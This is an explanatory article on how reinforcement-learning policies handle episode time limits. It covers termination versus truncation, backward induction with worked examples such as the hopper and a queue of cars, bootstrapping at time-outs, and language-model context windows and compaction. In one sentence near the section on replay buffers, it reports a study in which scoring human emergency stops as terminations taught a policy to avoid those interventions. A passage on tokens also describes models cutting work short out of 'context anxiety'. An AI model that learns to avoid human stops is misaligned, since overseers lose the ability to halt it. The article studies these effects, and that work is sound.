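# Policies trained under a time limit and used where there is no deadline

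## What is a time limit in training, and what can a policy know about it?

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Training usually runs in episodes, in which the system acts for a while before the environment returns to a starting position. Most set-ups also have a time limit, which caps the length of an episode. This limit is often removed after training. A walking robot, for example, may need to walk for longer than the few seconds its training episodes lasted. How the system behaves beyond the limit depends on how the limit was handled in training and on whether the system's input shows how much time remains.

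### A hopper that restarts every 300 steps

The Hopper, a common test problem, is a simulated one-legged figure that moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. According to the *Hopper* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a software library of such problems, the controller receives eleven numbers at each step: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It responds with three torques, one for each joint. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, or eight seconds. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shortens the episode to 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds, in some of its experiments. At that length, a competent hopper is usually still in mid-stride when the episode is reset.

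The hopper's *state* is its pose and velocities at a given step, and its *action* is the three torques. The *reward* is a number given after every step. Here it is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. For the hopper it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it collects over time.

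"Over time" needs a definition. The usual one is the discounted *return*, the sum of all later rewards, in which every further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

This sum has no last term. If nothing counts after step $T$, the sum stops there:

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

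The discount keeps an endless sum finite and gives early rewards more weight. Murphy (2024) explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by $\gamma$ amounts to assuming a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected lifetime is on the order of 100 steps, which for the hopper is 0.8 seconds. A policy can therefore be short-sighted even without a time limit, although the discount is the same at every step, whereas a deadline gets closer.

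With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, a hopper that earns exactly 1 per step and never falls has a return of 100 from any step. With a limit of 300 steps, its return is about 95 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and just under 10 with 10 steps left, even though its pose could be identical at all three moments.

Nobody knows these sums in advance for a real policy, so most algorithms estimate them. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under the current policy. To improve the estimate for a state without waiting for the episode to end, an algorithm can add the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. In the example without a limit, a reward of 1 and a next state with a value of 100 give 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is the correct value.

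### Termination and truncation

A hopper episode ends when the hopper falls, meaning that its torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The hopper can earn no further reward after a fall, so the value of that state is zero. The episode also ends when the step counter reaches 300, even if the hopper is upright and in mid-hop.

In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call an ending *termination* if it depends on the state the agent has reached, and *truncation* if a time limit stops an episode that could have gone on. They illustrate the distinction with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the policy loses nothing by crossing the line so fast that the car will hit the wall a moment later. If the finish is a truncation, the policy has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is somewhat slower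 over the counted laps but safer at the end of them.

Whether a time-out is a termination or a truncation depends on the task. If the goal is to find out how far a hopper can get in 2.4 seconds, the deadline is part of the task. This is called a *finite-horizon* task, and its 300th step is a termination like any other. Teaching a machine to hop is a *continuing task*, which has no natural end, so the limit is there only for convenience in training. Without a limit, an agent may wander in circles indefinitely, and frequent resets expose the policy to a wider range of situations than one long run would. Truncation can also happen for reasons other than time, such as when a simulator stops a robot that has left the permitted area, even though the edge of that area has nothing to do with the task.

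For years the standard software did not clearly separate episodes that reached a terminal state from those cut off by a time limit. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced Gymnasium's predecessor, described episodes that run until the environment reaches a terminal state, and the library reported every ending through a single true-or-false signal called "done". A separate entry in a dictionary of extra information recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know about it. The Farama Foundation reported in a post that, in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a widely taught algorithm, handled the two endings correctly. The mistake matters because the type of ending determines whether a bootstrapping algorithm should add an estimate of future value at the last step.

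The repair came in two stages, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*. Version 0.25 introduced separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals in July 2022, and version 0.26 made them the default that September. The developers had considered a less disruptive change, putting the extra information inside the "done" signal, but rejected it because faulty programs would have kept running without an error message. Gymnasium began as a fork of version 0.26 and kept the separate signals. They are now ordinary practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as part of the standard interface, and *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also uses them.

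### Why a real deadline is part of the state

If the deadline is real and only the first 2.4 seconds count, a hopper at step 10 and a hopper at step 290 may face different problems even in the same pose. A risky lunge that ends in a fall would ruin the attempt at step 10 but might improve the result at step 290.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that a state has the *Markov property*, meaning that it contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. With a real deadline, the eleven numbers no longer meet that condition. Pardo and colleagues describe the task as a stack of $T$ copies of the same world, in which every action leads down to the next copy and the last copy leads only to the end. A policy that receives the pose but not its level in the stack has only partial information, so it can't distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining, a problem called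 state aliasing.

A learner that isn't given the remaining time averages over situations that differ only in how much time is left. On a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, Pardo and colleagues compared the value estimates of two versions of the same algorithm. The version that received the remaining time learned estimates that fell as the limit approached, while the other slowly settled on one constant for the whole episode. Without a clock, the learner experiences the deadline as a random chance that the episode will end from any given state. That chance depends on the learner's own behaviour. If the agent spends the whole episode in its starting state, it will experience an ending there once every $T$ steps, but if it always leaves immediately, it will never experience one there.

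The remedy is to include the remaining time in the state, so that the value function becomes $v(s, T-t)$. If the limit is fixed, the number of steps already taken works equally well. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* states that finite-horizon tasks require this information in the state. Continuing tasks do not, because the truncation is not part of the task.

### A clock, a clue or a habit

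Whether or not the designer wants a policy to depend on time, the dependence can enter by three routes.

The simplest way to inform a policy about the time limit is to include a clock in its observations. Gymnasium has a component that supplies the current step. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the hopper's observations as a single number scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With this input and a 300-step limit, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would make it fall if the simulation continued.

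A policy can also estimate elapsed time from other inputs, such as the distance a hopper has covered. At a steady two metres per second, a position reading of 4.5 metres implies that 281 steps have passed and about 19 remain. Pardo and colleagues name forward distance as one reason why policies without a clock often perform reasonably well under a time limit. Gymnasium omits the hopper's horizontal position from its observations by default, to encourage behaviour that does not depend on location, and this also removes the information about time. Memory is harder to remove. A policy that receives a run of past observations, or uses a recurrent network to carry information between steps, can in principle work out how long it has been running.

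A time limit can also shape the behaviour of a policy whose input contains no information about time. Training favours the fixed rule that scores best on average over 300-step episodes from a standing start, and it puts no direct pressure on behaviour in situations that arise only later. In one condition, with no clock and no discounting, Pardo and colleagues found that the hopper learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for being upright. This suggests that the limit affected the policy, but training was very unstable in this condition, so inaccurate value estimates may explain the behaviour as much as the episode length does.

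These routes call for different tests. An experimenter can feed a false number to a clock input, or shift a position reading, and watch whether the behaviour changes. A habit has no such input to alter, so detecting it requires comparing policies trained with different limits. The effect of a limit may be too small to notice if episodes are so long that time-outs hardly ever happen, or if the discount makes the distant future negligible anyway.

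### Tokens, turns and the context window

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It becomes an agent when it repeatedly writes a message or calls a tool, such as a code runner, and reads the result. In the terms used for the hopper, the transcript so far is the state and the next stretch of text is the action. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance if the finished code passes its tests. One recorded attempt is called a *rollout*. The limit is usually a maximum number of tokens or turns rather than seconds.

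A model's *context window* also imposes a limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text that a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The company's current models have windows of a million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Instructions, tool definitions, tool results and the model's own output all count toward the limit and accumulate across turns. If a recent model reaches the limit partway through a response, generation stops and the interface returns a code that identifies the window as the reason. This code serves much the same purpose as Gymnasium's "truncated" signal.

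Some language models also have a clock. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive the size of their context window at the start and an updated count of the remaining tokens after each tool call. Anthropic's other models do not, though developers can give some of them an explicit budget for a task. The natural clue is the length of the transcript. A simulator can withhold the hopper's position without harming the task, but developers can't withhold the transcript from a language model, which needs it to do the work. Language models can also form habits, and developers suspect that a mixture of clue and habit causes "context anxiety", their informal name for a model cutting work short as if its window were nearly full when there is room left.

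*Compaction* lets a run continue past the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a system that detects when the input has passed a set number of tokens, has the model summarize the conversation so far, and continues the work from that summary. OpenAI offers a similar function, which carries the important earlier state and reasoning into the next window in an encrypted item that people cannot read. After compaction the transcript is short again, although the task may be many hours old, so its length no longer indicates how long the agent has been working.

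"No deadline" means that the task has no fixed end for the policy to plan around and that the limit from training no longer applies. The system may still stop, for example when its battery runs down or a user closes the session. For the hopper, removing the limit only requires letting the simulation continue. Pardo and colleagues trained one hopper in episodes of 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, treating time-outs as interruptions, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, more than two hours. The physics is the same after the time limit as before it. That continuity isn't guaranteed for a language-model agent that continues through compaction, because compaction replaces part of its state with a summary.

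## What does the best policy do as a deadline approaches?

For a small problem with known rules, a short calculation gives the best policy under a time limit without any training. The calculation starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works back to the first. It shows why a policy that can tell how much time is left may behave sensibly for most of an episode and then do something at the end that looks like a fault.

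### Backward induction

Let $V_k(s)$ be the most reward that any policy can expect from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. With no steps left nothing more counts, so $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state. For larger $k$,

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + V_{k-1}(s')\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ and $s'$ is the state that follows. The values for one remaining step give the values for two, those give the values for three, and so on back to the start. This procedure is *backward induction*. At each stage it also records which action achieved the maximum, so it produces a separate rule for each number of remaining steps.

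The idea comes from dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, stated the principle that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. He also showed that when the number of stages is unlimited, a single function of the state replaces the whole sequence $V_1, V_2, V_3, \ldots$. The number of stages left is then always unlimited, so the best action depends on the state alone. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes the case with a deadline, where the agent takes the best action for $h$ remaining steps, then the best action for $h-1$, and so on until one step remains.

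*Reinforcement Learning with Time* (Harada, 1997) brought the finite-horizon case into reinforcement learning. An ordinary algorithm for endless tasks can solve this case if the designer adds time to the state, but Harada showed that this is inefficient because it ignores what is already known about the environment's structure. Pardo and colleagues say Harada was the first in the field to show that time matters in such problems, and that later researchers largely overlooked this result.

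A policy found by backward induction is optimal for its deadline. Its last few actions may look reckless or lazy, but no other actions would have earned more on average. Those actions are a mistake only if the designer also cared about what happens after the deadline.

### A trap that costs nothing on the last step

The Last Moment problem, which Pardo and colleagues devised, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every step there gives a reward of -1.

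With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping immediately earns 1 and then loses 1 in the trap, for a total of 0, while staying for one step and then jumping earns 1. With ten steps left, jumping immediately totals −8, while waiting until the last step to jump still earns 1. The best policy for $T = 10$ therefore stays nine times and jumps on the tenth step.

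If the run then continues to step 100, the agent spends 90 more steps in the trap and its total is 1 − 90 = −89, while an agent that never jumped would have 0. The jump was right for a ten-step problem but very bad for a hundred-step one, even though the two states are the same in both.

Without a clock, the agent can't time the jump. It has to use the same rule at every visit to A, and for $T = 10$ the best such rule is to stay, even if the agent may choose at random. With a clock, the agent earns 1 more point under the deadline, but it ends up in the trap if it still acts on the clock once the deadline is gone.

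Discounting alone would rarely produce this behaviour. With no deadline and a discount factor $\gamma$, a jump is worth $1 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is −98 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An optimal agent would jump only if $\gamma$ were below 0.5, and it would then jump on the first step.

### Taking risks

In the Queue of Cars problem, also from Pardo and colleagues, a driver is stuck behind a slow line of traffic, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

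With nine steps left, the car has to advance on every step to reach the exit in time. Always waiting in the queue succeeds with probability $0.5^9$, or about 0.2%, and always overtaking succeeds with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%. With no deadline, a driver who always waits is certain to arrive eventually, but one who always overtakes has an 8/9 chance of clearing each slot without crashing, and so reaches the exit only about 35% of the time.

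Between these extremes the best move depends on both distance and time. One slot from the exit with two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. With a single step left, overtaking wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Backward induction, without discounting, gives these results for longer distances:

| Slots to the exit | Exit out of reach | Overtaking is best | Waiting is best |
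|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steps left | 1 step left | 2 or more |
| 2 | 1 or fewer | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 2 or fewer | 3–4 | 5 or more |
| 5 | 4 or fewer | 5–7 | 8 or more |
| 7 | 6 or fewer | 7–9 | 10 or more |
| 9 | 8 or fewer | 9–12 | 13 or more |

With 13 steps for the nine slots, the best policy adapts to the time left and reaches the exit about 46% of the time, compared with 34% for constant overtaking and 13% for constant waiting. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the problem with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. An agent that received the remaining time as input learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without that input settled on various worse mixtures of overtaking and waiting, depending on the random numbers that started their training. Pardo and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that these agents could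 vary their driving only by position, so they could not tell when they needed to hurry.

The driver takes risks because the reward is all or nothing. A driver who is one slot short when time runs out gets the same zero as one who crashed, so once waiting is likely to fail, the driver has little to lose by risking a crash. A penalty for crashing would discourage this, and if it were more than 3, the driver would wait even on the last step, one slot from the exit.

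Robot football shows the same effect with a score. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) models a team that chooses among three styles of play at each step of a 120-step match. Balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of a goal. Offensive play gives the team 25% and its opponents 50%, and defensive play gives them 1% and 2%. If the team aims to maximise its expected goal difference, balanced play is best at every step, so a deadline alone is not enough to produce late risk-taking.

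McMillen and Veloso then changed the reward to 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With one step left, a team that is one goal down should now play offensively, which gives it a 25% chance of a draw, compared with 5% from balanced play. The opponents are even more likely to score, but this no longer matters because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team that is one goal up should defend, because this cuts the chance of conceding to 2%. Over the whole match, the best policy wins about 50% of the time and loses 35%, while constant balanced play wins and loses 44% each. As time runs out, the team switches style at smaller goal differences.

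The same deadline makes a losing team reckless and a winning team cautious, so the policy must depend on the score as well as the time left. McMillen and Veloso added both to the state before solving the problem. The university lecture notes *Finite horizon model* make a similar point with a two-game chess match, followed by sudden death if the score is level. Bold play wins a game with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses, while timid play draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses. The best plan fixed in advance wins the match about 43% of the time. A player who plays timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise wins nearly 54% of the time, even though each bold game is more likely to be lost than won.

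### Spending what will not be needed

The hopper receives its reward at every step rather than as an all-or-nothing prize. Even so, the version with a clock dives at the end of its 300 steps, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The version without a clock did not learn to dive.

To keep going, a hopper has to get its foot back under its body before each landing, which limits how hard it can throw itself forward. Near step 300, the next landing no longer matters. Falling also takes time, since even in free fall a body drops only about 13 centimetres in 20 steps. The hopper can therefore give up its balance, collect reward for the extra speed and reach the time limit before its torso sinks to the height that ends the episode.

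Whether a hopper should dive forward near the time limit depends on whether the episode ends there. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that it moves at 2 metres per second, earns 3 points per step and could double its speed for 20 steps by diving. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the dive earns about 36 extra points. If the episode ends after those 20 steps, the hopper loses nothing by diving. If the simulation continues, the hopper falls, which ends the run moments after the old limit and loses about 245 points of future reward.

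Balance, a well-maintained machine and a full warehouse are valuable because of what they make possible later, but the reward counts only current performance, not the condition in which things are left. *Finite horizon model* includes a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears and can be repaired for a fixed price. If a repair costs 10 and saves 3 at each stage, the best policy maintains the machine while at least four stages remain, then lets it wear out.

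Economists and production planners have long called this an *end effect*. Porter (1970) observed that planning models with a fixed final year gave no reason to invest in the last years, since the new capacity would produce goods only after the period the model covered. In production planning, *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (2001) reports that short horizons commonly lead to plans that run stocks down to zero. If the business carries on, it may then run out of goods or pay too often to restart production.

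Information also loses value near a deadline. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a gambler with a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines, and point out that a longer game justifies more exploration. Suppose one machine is known to pay 1 on 60% of pulls, and a new machine is equally likely to have any payout rate. With four pulls left, the gambler should try the new machine first, for an expected total of 2.43 instead of 2.40. With three pulls left, the gambler should stay with the familiar machine, for an expected total of 1.80 instead of 1.78, because too few pulls would remain to profit from a good discovery.

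How early this behaviour begins depends on how long an investment takes to recover the reward it gives up at first. The repair stops being worthwhile three stages from the end and the experiment three pulls from the end, whether the period lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If the period is too short to recover that reward, the best policy never makes the investment, so a short time limit can change even an agent's first action. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three routes. The best route over five steps is the one that gives reward soonest (6 points, against 0 for each of the others), while the best route for the long-run average is the one that gives the most reward per step.

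### Giving up

The driver in the queue can't reach the exit in time with eight steps left and nine slots to go. Waiting and overtaking are both worth zero, so backward induction can't rank one above the other. McMillen and Veloso found the same kind of tie in their football matches. At most one goal can be scored per step, so a lead larger than the number of remaining steps is safe whatever either side does. Their program chose balanced play in those situations only because that was its default.

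The agent becomes indifferent between actions because the reward gives no credit for partial progress. If the reward also penalizes effort, the agent prefers to do nothing. In Pardo and colleagues' small gridworld, where the agent loses 1 point of reward for each move, the best policy is to stand still whenever no goal is close enough to reach in the time left.

A penalty for each attempt can also make it best to give up while success is still possible. Suppose the driver can pull over without penalty, but each attempt to move forward carries a penalty of 0.04. With nine steps left for nine slots, the chance of success is 13%, and the driver would make a little over four attempts on average before arriving, crashing or falling behind schedule. The expected penalties would total about 0.17, more than the expected reward of 0.13, so the best policy pulls over at once.

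Removing the deadline affects the two cases differently. A driver who has pulled over clearly prefers to stop, and will miss an exit that he was certain to reach by waiting. An indifferent driver might do anything. In a hopeless position every action earns the same, so training doesn't favour any of them, and the learned behaviour may be a side effect of what the policy learned elsewhere. If that behaviour is overtaking, the driver risks a crash for no benefit once there is time to wait.

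### Stopping tidily

Deadlines can also make an agent finish its work in an orderly way when the reward depends on how things stand at the end, or when only completed work counts. *Finite horizon model* gives the example of someone who has to sell an asset and receives one offer at a time. If each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and selling early earns no interest, the seller should refuse anything below about 74 when four more offers are to come. The threshold falls to 62.5 with two to come and 50 with one, and the seller should accept the last offer whatever it is.

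Selling for 55 near the deadline is sensible because an unsold asset would be worth nothing to the seller afterwards. A seller who had no deadline and lost nothing by waiting would hold out for more, so a habit of accepting 55 would lose money if offers kept coming. An ending like this, in which the sale is completed and nothing breaks, is harder to recognise as an effect of a time limit than a fall or a crash, but it can also sacrifice reward that was still available.

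The other way to make a policy end in a good state is to assign a value to the final state. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) includes this *terminal reward*, or scrap value, in the standard description of a finite-horizon problem. In backward induction, it replaces the zero in $V_0(s)$. In the Last Moment problem, a penalty of more than 1 for ending in state B keeps the agent in state A throughout. A hopper that received a few hundred points for being able to continue at step 300 would have a strong incentive to land on its foot.

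It is hard to choose the right value for what is left at the deadline. The agent still runs down its resources if the value is too low, and hoards them if it is too high. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* derives a value for leftover stock that makes the short-term plan match the best long-term plan, provided demand in each period equals its long-run average. Grinold (1983), in *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects*, compared four corrections for multistage planning models, particularly those used in energy planning, and judged that the best one would be hard to adopt widely because it was not simple. A reinforcement learner can estimate the value of the final state from its own experience, and the bootstrapped treatment of a time-out uses that estimate in place of zero.

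## How does the scoring of a time-out change what is learned?

A bootstrapping algorithm learns from one step at a time. After each step it computes a *target*, an updated guess at what the previous state was worth, and moves its estimate for that state a little way toward it. Actions that lead to higher targets than expected become more likely. A time limit affects learning through the target for the last step, where the algorithm either adds the estimated value of the state it has reached or leaves it out. If there is a clock, the estimate also depends on the time left. Three designs are common:

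| Design | Ordinary step | Termination | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal treatment, no clock | $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Terminal treatment, with clock | $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s', k-1)$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Bootstrapped treatment | $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ | $r$ | $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ |

Here $s'$ is the state after the step, and $k$ is the number of steps left when the step begins. In code, the difference between the top and bottom rows can be a single word. The Farama Foundation's example of faulty code multiplies the next state's value by one minus "done", which is zero at every ending. The corrected line uses one minus "terminated", which is zero only at a real end.

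Giving the policy the remaining time as an input suits a task with a real deadline, while bootstrapping at time-outs suits a task that continues past them. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that receives its task reward only at the end of a six-second episode, and only if it has not crashed. The developers gave both the policy and the value function the remaining time as an input. They also removed the bootstrapping that their software normally applied at time-outs, and training became more stable.

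### One estimate for 300 different moments

For the hopper that earns 1 per step and never falls, with a discount factor of 0.99, every state is worth 100 if the task continues after the time-out. If only rewards before the time-out count, the value drops from 95 with 300 steps left to 9.6 with 10 left and 1 on the last step. A learner that is given the time remaining can represent all these values, but one that bootstraps at the time-out only has to learn the value 100, because its target is 100 even there.

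The terminal treatment without a clock has to fit a single estimate to all 300 moments. The target is $1 + 0.99\hat{v}$ on 299 of them and 1 on the last. The estimate stops moving, on average, when it equals the mean of these targets:

$$\hat{v} = 1 + \frac{299}{300} \times 0.99\,\hat{v} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{v} \approx 75$$

For a real deadline, an estimate of 75 is correct only about 139 steps from the end. It is too low before then and too high after. For a continuing task, it is always too low. A method that averages complete returns instead of bootstrapping would settle at about 69.

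Time-outs lower value estimates most for states that tend to come late in an episode, and they make actions with delayed benefits look worse than they are. These uneven errors can change the policy because the algorithm chooses between actions by comparing their values. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, the policy would hardly change. Each time-out also adds noise. When the estimate is 75 and the target is 1, the algorithm lowers its estimate for whatever action the hopper took on that step, even though no other action would have prevented the time-out.

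Pardo and colleagues used PPO to compare the two terminal designs, with and without a clock, on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the version without a clock often kept pace at first and then levelled off, for example on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They attribute this to agents reaching the time limit more often as they improve, which makes the contradictory targets more common. Without discounting, the version without a clock often failed badly. In that setting, the value of a steady reward of 1 per step ranges from 1,000 at the start to 1 at the end.

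### Two goals and three policies

In the small gridworld mentioned earlier, each move has a penalty of 1 and standing still has no penalty. One corner holds a goal worth 50, and the opposite corner holds a goal worth 20. An episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or has taken three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which here keeps a table with one value for each action in each cell, and had them act randomly during training.

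For the terminal treatment without a clock, they reason that a cell away from the goals will have one, two or three steps left equally often. The target therefore includes the next cell's value two-thirds of the time, which gives

$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times \max v(s')$$

This formula and the two other targets give the following values for heading toward the large goal, or standing still if it is out of reach:

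| Moves to the large goal | Terminal, no clock | Terminal, clock at 3 steps | Bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

A cell next to the small goal is worth 19 if the agent steps into that goal. The bootstrapped agent values a cell five moves from the large goal at 43, so it walks past the small goal to reach the large one. The agent with a clock heads for the closest goal it can reach in time and otherwise stands still. The agent with neither a clock nor bootstrapping always heads for the closest goal, even when it has no chance of reaching it.

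That last policy is wrong for both tasks. With a real three-step deadline, it loses points by moving toward goals it can't reach in time, and with no deadline, it takes 20 points when it could get 50. Its values are too low where the large goal is within reach and too high where it isn't, because the bootstrapped targets spread value outward from cell to cell.

This agent fails even though it has enough information to follow the best policy. Every episode starts with three steps left, so it could learn which cells are within three moves of a goal and stand still in the others. Pardo and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo methods, which learn from complete returns, avoid the leak because they add no optimistic estimate to the penalties from a walk that runs out of time. An agent trained with those methods would still need to know the time in the Last Moment problem, where the right action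 in the same state changes with time.

### Running past the training limit

To test policies for continuing tasks, Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps, then evaluated them in runs of up to a million steps. On both tasks, agents that bootstrapped at the time-out clearly outperformed agents that treated it as terminal.

The comparison of scores is weaker evidence about long runs than the million-step limit suggests. The score was the sum of rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a hopper that earned a steady reward and fell at step 301 would lose only about 5% of its score. Any advantage much larger than that must come from the first 300 steps, so the bootstrapped agents had mostly learned to move better within the training time limit. The hopper mentioned earlier, which trained in 200-step episodes and kept going for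 a million steps, is much more direct evidence of endurance.

Infinite Cube Pusher, a task designed for this purpose, has a more suitable score. A ball pushes a cube across a walled floor to a target, and the agent receives 1 point each time the cube gets there. The target then moves to a new random position, and the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. Evaluation lasted 1,000 steps and counted the targets reached, with no discounting. The bootstrapped agent again did far better.

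The short training limit puts the terminal treatment at a disadvantage. The episode is nearly over by the time the cube reaches its first target, so the agent is rarely rewarded for leaving the ball well placed for the next push. Under the bootstrapped treatment, the agent can estimate that benefit from other episodes that began with the ball and cube in similar positions. The agents may also have differed in how well they learned to reach the first target. Testing both over 50 steps as well as 1,000 would separate this difference from the effect of running longer.

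### When the learner reuses old experience

Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that a large buffer can slow learning badly. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result in one of the original gridworlds, where the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches the goal and episodes time out after 200 steps. When they applied the bootstrapped treatment, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference.

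The pattern of time-outs changes as the agent improves, so stored time-outs become out of date. If each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, a cell 40 steps from the goal should be worth −40. But if an episode times out as the agent leaves that cell, treating the time-out as terminal gives a target of −1, the correct value for a cell one step from the goal. Early in training, the agent wanders and times out in many such places. Once competent, it rarely times out, but a large replay buffer keeps supplying time-outs from early training.

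In this gridworld, scoring a time-out as a termination makes a state look better than it is, because the penalties appear to stop. For the hopper, which earns positive rewards, it makes the state look worse. The scoring matters more when the agent can influence whether the episode is cut off, as with a human's emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), scoring such stops as terminations was enough to teach a policy to avoid them, even with the fine-tuning reward set to zero.

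The value added at a time-out must come from the right formula, applied to the state the episode had reached. Simulators often reset automatically, so the next state in the record belongs to a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations, which therefore requires a separate continuation value at each truncation. If a program used the state after the reset instead, a hopper that was toppling over at the time-out would be credited with the value of a fresh start.

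Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, address this problem in SAC, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. They store the robot's last observation before the reset and recalculate its value each time the algorithm reuses that step, because the value function and the policy keep changing. PPO can calculate the value immediately because it discards its data after each round of updates. With this and several other changes, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues did not test the time-out correction separately, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

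### Random time limits

A designer could also try to hide the deadline by ending episodes at random. Suppose each step has a probability $p$ of being the last, and the algorithm scores this ending as terminal. The target is $r$ with probability $p$ and $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ otherwise, so on average it is

$$p\,r + (1-p)\left[r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')\right] = r + \gamma(1-p)\,\hat{v}(s')$$

This is the ordinary target for a task with no time limit and a discount factor of $\gamma(1-p)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 1/300$, the new discount factor is 0.9867, and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, falls from 100 steps to about 75. The clockless hopper's estimate under a fixed limit of 300 steps is also about 75, because one in 300 of its training steps is likewise the last in an episode.

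The result extends the link between discounting and random endings that Murphy describes. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) credits this link to Derman (1970) and adds that the discounted problem and the randomly ending one are equal only in expectation, so they may behave differently in numerical work. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted setting as finite-horizon and says that people often mistake it for infinite-horizon.

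A constant chance of ending gives the agent no reason to behave differently near the end, because the expected time remaining is the same at every step. With the invented figures used earlier for the hopper's dive, diving at any step would gain about 35 points and lose about 173. But the agent also gives less weight to distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away now counts for 26% of its full value instead of 37%, so the agent will reject some short-term sacrifices that would be worthwhile in a continuing task.

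The designer can sometimes compensate by raising $\gamma$. With episodes of 300 steps on average, a discount factor of 0.9933 restores the horizon of 100. But if episodes average 50 steps, the horizon cannot exceed 50 even without discounting. The bootstrapped treatment avoids this limit because a time-out, whether fixed or random, doesn't change its target.

Random limits with other distributions don't work as well. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) proves that the expected total reward weights the reward at step $h$ by the probability that the episode lasts at least $h$ steps. If the chance of ending is constant, the weights shrink by the same factor at every step. If the limit is fixed at 300 steps, they are 1 up to step 300 and 0 afterwards. If the limit is equally likely to be any number from 201 to 400, the chance that the current step is the last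 is zero at step 200, about 1% at step 300 and 9% at step 390, so an agent that can tell how long it has been running would still have reason to behave differently late in the episode.

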